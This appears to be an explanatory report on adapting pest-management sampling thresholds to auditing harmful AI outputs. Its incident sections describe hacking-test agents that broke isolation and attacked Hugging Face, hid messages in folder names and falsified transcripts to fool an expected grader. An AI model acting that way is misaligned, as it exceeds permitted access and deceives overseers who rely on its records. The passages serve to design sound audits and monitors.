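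A second simulation used reports from people refused mortgages. Among 115 combinations of race, sex and age, it looked for groups in which applicants with healthy finances were refused unusually often. When these applicants were the likeliest to report, the betting test needed 638 reports on average to flag a group overrepresented by a factor of more than 1.2. For a factor of 1.8, it needed about 16,400. Across all settings, the groups it flagged had 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate of harm. A faster, approximate test was less dependable. In one setting where applicants with the worst finances were the likeliest to report, it flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times the norm.

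For AI services, the assumption about reporting may fail because users of one application might organise a campaign of complaints, while people whom a chatbot has misled may never realise there is anything to report. A group that stands out in the reports is a good place to draw a random sample, but groups with no reports also need a share of the sample.

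## When a threshold can be carried over to AI systems

Most of the methods described so far come from fields, orchards and factories. An auditor of AI outputs can borrow the formula growers use to calculate a threshold, their plan for sampling a field, or the threshold value itself. These depend on different assumptions, so an auditor may be able to use one but not the others.

### Formula, plan and number

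The cost formula is the easiest to carry over because nothing in it is specific to insects. It sets the cost of an intervention equal to the damage the intervention prevents, which a company can do for a filter just as a grower does for a spray. The formula assumes that damage rises in proportion to the number of harms, and using it requires knowing what share of the harm the intervention prevents. None of the AI audits described so far sets its threshold with such a formula, and there may be no published audit that does. The evidence on borrowing thresholds and plans therefore comes mostly from farming and forestry.

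The mathematics of Wald's test carries over from aphids to AI conversations, but the stop lines depend on how clustered the harms are, so an auditor has to measure the clustering again for each system. The lines may still need adjusting because Wald's formulas are approximate. Fowler (1985), in *The use of Wald's sequential probability ratio test*, suggests simulating the plan and moving the lines until the actual error rates are about equal to the intended ones.

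A threshold's numerical value rarely carries over, even between two varieties of the same crop. Galvan and colleagues counted lady beetles in vineyards. These beetles can spoil the taste of wine when they are pressed with the grapes. At the time, tasters had established a threshold for only one variety, Riesling, at about 0.2 beetles per bunch. The vineyards in the study grew three other varieties, so the researchers prepared sampling plans for six possible thresholds instead of relying on Riesling's.

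Two AI services can need different thresholds even if they run the same model. Suppose a second service has the same filter costs and the same harms as the invented service, but only 1 million conversations a week. Tightening its filters still breaks even at 1,000 harmful conversations a week, which is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the second company copied the first one's threshold, it would tighten its filters at 100 harmful conversations a week and pay $2,000 for each one it prevented, when each does $200 of damage.

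### Known chances of selection

An auditor needs to know each output's chance of selection to turn a count into a rate. Growers who sample for insects seldom know the equivalent chance. Binns and Nyrop quote an older review's remark that very little insect sampling is truly random. They add that a scout who walks a path through a field and stops early isn't taking independent samples, and that in practice a representative sample may matter more than a random one. An auditor can do better because a program can draw from a log at random, but the draw can only cover every output if the log is complete.

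An incident in July 2026 shows how incomplete a first set of records can be. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a server that supplied them with software. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

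OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and could trace only 25% of about 300 messages about the attack. It then supplied a much wider set of transcripts, and the investigators could match nearly all of 100 random messages to an agent in that set.

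An auditor can run the same check with any list kept separately from the log, such as billing records or confirmed complaints. The auditor draws entries from the list at random and counts how many appear in the log. The list will have gaps too. In the incident, agents also communicated outside the main message board, and an auditor can't tell from a sample of the board's messages how much of that communication the transcripts missed.

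An auditor is less likely to raise the alarm when harms are missing from the log, overlooked by the judge or concealed by the system. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases. The table applies to the fixed plan of reading 105,000 random conversations and acting if six harmful ones are found.

| Share of harmful conversations the auditor can't see | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
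| None | 5% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A third | 30% |
| Half | 57% |
| Three quarters | 95% |

A larger sample solves the problem if the auditor knows the share, but otherwise the audit can fail with no sign that anything is wrong.

### A stable relation between variance and mean

A sampling plan based on the clustering in one field can be wrong for another. McAuslane, Ellis and Allen (1987) designed a version of Wald's test for adult corn rootworms, beetles that attack corn, in southern Ontario. They needed separate stop lines for first-year fields and for all others because k differed between the two. The lines had almost the same slope (0.98 and 0.99 beetles per sample), so the threshold was almost the same. But the gap between the upper and lower lines was about a third wider in first-year fields, which implies that the beetles there were more clustered.

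The published lines fit a plan with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a missed alarm. If the researchers set them that way, then by Wald's formulas, a scout who used the lines for older fields in a first-year field would have had about a 17% chance of a false alarm and a 9% chance of a missed alarm.

It also isn't safe to guess k from how similar two places look. Díaz-Padilla, López-Arroyo and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 3 million records from sticky traps across Mexico, set for an insect that spreads a lethal citrus disease. Their estimates of k ranged from 0.018 to 0.225, and the differences didn't follow region or type of citrus, so they produced 18 sampling plans, one for each state. At their threshold of 0.2 insects per trap, a grower would need 66 traps for a 95% chance of catching at least one insect if k had the lowest value, and 21 if it had the highest. k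 could differ just as much between two chatbots with similar users.

Fitting Taylor's power law instead of a single k doesn't remove the problem. Binns and Nyrop warned that its exponent, b, may also vary with the site and with pesticide use. In the vineyards, Galvan and colleagues found that b did not differ significantly between grape varieties but the other parameter, a, did, so varieties with the same average number of beetles had different variances.

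The effect of pesticides is a problem for auditors because it means an intervention can invalidate the sampling plan that led to it. Suppose a tighter filter stops most people who try a harmful request once and give up, but a few persistent users find ways around it. The remaining harm is rarer but more clustered. An auditor who samples whole accounts and uses the old k to decide when to lift the filter will be too confident in that decision.

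But an error in k doesn't always matter much, as Binns and Nyrop noted about Wald's test. Dobesberger (1989) simulated a sampling plan for the eggs of a forest moth in Newfoundland, with both a fixed and a changing k, and judged Wald's test acceptable. Warren and Chen (1986) found that setting k slightly too low can make decisions more accurate with only slightly more sampling.

How much k matters to an auditor depends mainly on how much they read from each cluster. Suppose again that all harm comes from bad accounts with 20 conversations a week each. Before an update, a fifth of a bad account's conversations are harmful. After it, three fifths are harmful, but there are fewer bad accounts, so the overall rate stays the same. The next table compares the two plans from earlier sections, each with 5% error rates before the update.

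| Plan | False alarms after the update | Missed alarms after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 504,000 conversations from whole accounts, act on 27 | 13% | 18% |
| 105,000 conversations drawn at random, act on six | 6% | 6% |

Clustering hardly affects a random sample of conversations because the sample seldom includes two from the same account. If the decision is about the overall rate, drawing single conversations therefore works better than trying to estimate k precisely. The auditor still needs k to audit accounts or applications as units.

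An auditor who simulates such a plan with different values of k should also include the scatter around Taylor's law. Binns and Nyrop point out that some of this scatter is natural variation between populations, which larger samples won't remove.

### Trying the plan on held-out logs

The best way to test a plan for a new place is to run it on data from there. Entomologists can do this on a computer by repeatedly sampling from counts they have already made. Galvan and colleagues picked 35 of their 49 sets of beetle counts at random to fit Taylor's law and kept the other 14 to test their counting plans. A program draws bunches at random from a test set until it reaches the plan's stop line, then records the estimate and the number of bunches. It does this 500 times. The researchers know the average of the full test set, so they can measure how far off the estimates are.

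The same researchers used all 49 sets both to build and to test their presence-or-absence plans, so the rate of correct decisions mentioned earlier, 83% to 96%, may be too optimistic for a new vineyard.

Carisse, Meloche and colleagues (2009) tested sampling plans for apple scab, a fungal disease, on data they hadn't used to build the models. The plans led to the right decision in 98% of simulations with a threshold of one scabbed leaf per 200 shoots, and in 95% with one per 100. So a plan can work on new data even when what it counts is fairly scarce, although one in 200 is still a hundred times the invented service's action threshold.

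After a model update, an auditor can do the same with logged outputs:

1. Fix the plan using weeks from before the update, including k and the stop lines.
2. Label a large block of conversations from after the update, keeping every sampled account whole, and calculate the block's harm rate.
3. Have a program sample from the block as the auditor would and record each decision. Repeat this 500 times.
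4. Compare the share of wrong decisions with the error rate that the plan is supposed to have.
5. Repeat the test on blocks from other weeks and applications.

The last step matters because all 500 runs draw on the same few bad accounts. With 500 runs, the auditor can measure a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points, but only for that one block. More runs would not show how the plan would do in a week with different bad accounts.

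The auditor should also hold out whole weeks or whole applications for testing the plan. Splitting conversations at random will put some from the same bad account in both the data for building the plan and the data for testing it, which will make the plan look better than it is.

The test needs many labels when harms are rare. At 100,000 labels a day, the largest budget Pinterest lists, a week's block contains 700,000 conversations, about 35 of them harmful at the action threshold. That is enough for a rough test at one harm rate. To test the break-even rate, which is twice as high, the auditor has to add harm to the block, either by duplicating the bad accounts or by increasing the number of harmful conversations in each. These methods give different error rates for a plan that samples whole accounts, so the auditor should try both.

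If the error rates are too high, the auditor can move the stop lines, as Fowler suggests. Until the test is finished, it is safer to use a low value of k and a larger sample for the updated model, as one would for an unfamiliar field.

### Damage that adds up

The cost formula assumes that every harm adds the same amount of damage, and the simplest sampling plans assume that one harmful output doesn't lead to others. Neither assumption held in the attack on Hugging Face.

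Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were taking part until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose above 90% within hours. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

An auditor who counted 700 attackers as 700 independent observations would therefore be far too confident about how such agents behave. If the correlation between any two of the 1,200 agents were 0.1, a hypothetical figure, the design effect would be about 121, and the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

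Drawing runs at random solves this problem for accounts but not for these agents, because the message board connected them even though they were working on separate tasks. A random sample would still give roughly the right share of attackers on the day, but it would reveal little about the next day, when one agent's discovery could turn hundreds of harmless runs into harmful ones.

To test for such links, an auditor can check whether harmful runs cluster in time, or share files, passwords or unusual wording, more often than they would by chance. If they do, the auditor should treat the linked runs as one unit.

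Some of the clustering came from a cause an auditor could have known in advance. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved. An auditor could have sampled the runs on unsolved tasks separately, just as an auditor of several models should sample each model separately.

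The damage wasn't proportional to the number of agents either, so no single figure for damage per harmful run can describe it. One agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and shared them, and later found how to read files. Another was the first to run commands on a server. Hundreds of others built on those discoveries. Stopping one of those two agents early might have prevented most of the damage, while stopping half of the 700 at random might have prevented very little.

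Damage can also rise while the number of incidents stays the same. OpenAI reviewed part of the training of the model that drove most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, rose sharply.

An auditor who only counts harmful outputs would miss such a change. Suppose the invented service's rate of harmful conversations stays at 1 in 20,000, but their average cost rises from $200 to $600. Break-even falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000, so the company should now tighten its filters. But an auditor following the fixed plan would still have a 57% chance of taking no action, because the rate of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

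An auditor can test for this by comparing the total damage in past weeks with the number of harms. If the average damage per harm changes with the number of harms, the damage doesn't simply add up. When harms vary in severity but are otherwise separate, weighting each one by the damage it does is enough. When harms build on one another, the auditor has to estimate the damage from the whole linked event. For harms such as a leaked password, which can lead to much worse ones, a fixed ceiling is more sensible than a break-even rate.

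### Growth slow enough for the sampling interval

A grower who checks a field every week relies on aphids not destroying the crop between checks. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day.

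Earlier detection might not have helped. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test, which were already using the software server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The delay in the threshold formula includes the time people take to decide, which can be longer than the time needed to collect evidence.

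At the invented service, the action threshold is half the break-even rate because harm doubles once during the two-week delay. If harm doubled every two days, it would double seven times in that delay, and the auditor would have to act at about eight harmful conversations a week. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor would have to read about 3.2 million conversations, a third of the traffic. If harm doubled every day, the threshold would fall below one conversation a week, and even reading every conversation wouldn't give enough warning.

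An auditor can test this condition by finding the fastest doubling time in past outbreaks and comparing it with the whole delay between sampling conversations and having a working filter. If the delay covers more than a few doublings, the company has to shorten it or check every output automatically. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they are carried out. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. Sampling is still useful alongside such a system for measuring what it lets through.

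### A judge whose errors are known

A judge's recall and false positive rate depend on the judge and the kind of output it reads. Entomologists have a milder version of this problem, and Binns and Nyrop advise checking whether the observer or the time of day affects the counts.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It missed some cases in which agents had falsified their transcripts, including one by the agent that started the message board. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, compared with about 50% in earlier searches with looser criteria.

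The investigators also noticed that the model often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worried that this made its summaries too charitable. A judge closely related to the audited model could miss the same problems that model does, so an auditor should try a judge from another developer on the same outputs.

This is another reason to collect new human labels after an update. If a judge that used to find every harm now misses half of them and nobody notices, the chance of a missed alarm rises from 5% to 57% (from the earlier table).

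### An intervention with a known effect

The formula also needs the share of harm that an intervention prevents, and that share can shrink, as it does when pests become resistant to a pesticide. Agents gained administrator access to the software server on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, and on 5 and 6 July it removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it knew of. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages through the replacement server, by writing them into folder names.

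Suppose users of the invented service learn to get around its filters, so that the filters prevent only 20% of harm instead of 60%. The break-even rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,300. A company that still acts at 1 in 10,000 pays $120,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm. The auditor can detect the drop in effectiveness by repeating the earlier randomised comparison at regular intervals, and should recalculate the threshold whenever the result changes.

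The setting a model runs in can matter even more than the filter. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's public products. An auditor therefore can't use a harm rate from a laboratory test as the starting belief for a deployed service, or assume that a safeguard will have the same effect in both.

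### No response to the audit

AI systems, their users and the companies that run them may all behave differently because someone is auditing the outputs. Insects don't react to being counted, so pest management offers the least help with this condition.

The agents in the incident wrongly expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found output falsified this way in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials. They found no case where an agent had altered the original record afterwards, though they couldn't rule it out.

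The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the grader, not people. That is only slightly reassuring, because auditors of large services also rely on automated judges. If a system learned to conceal a third of its harmful outputs, an auditor following the fixed plan would miss a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 in 30% of audits.

If the auditor draws a random sample only after the week has ended, nobody can behave well just in the conversations that will be sampled. But random sampling doesn't protect against harm that someone hides or rearranges. For instance, a user can spread one harmful project over ten accounts so that no account has enough harmful conversations to reach a tally threshold.

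To test for concealment, an auditor can compare the log with a record that the AI system can't reach, such as network traffic collected by a separate machine. The auditor can also announce some audits and not others, then compare the harm rates. A lower rate in weeks with announced audits would suggest that someone is responding to the audit, though when harms are rare it could take many weeks to distinguish a real difference from chance.

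A company can unintentionally undermine the audit by training its model to avoid outputs that the judge flags, because the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of harm that the judge detects. The measured rate then falls faster than the real one. A second judge that the company never uses in training can reveal this, because its count will stay high while the first judge's count drops.
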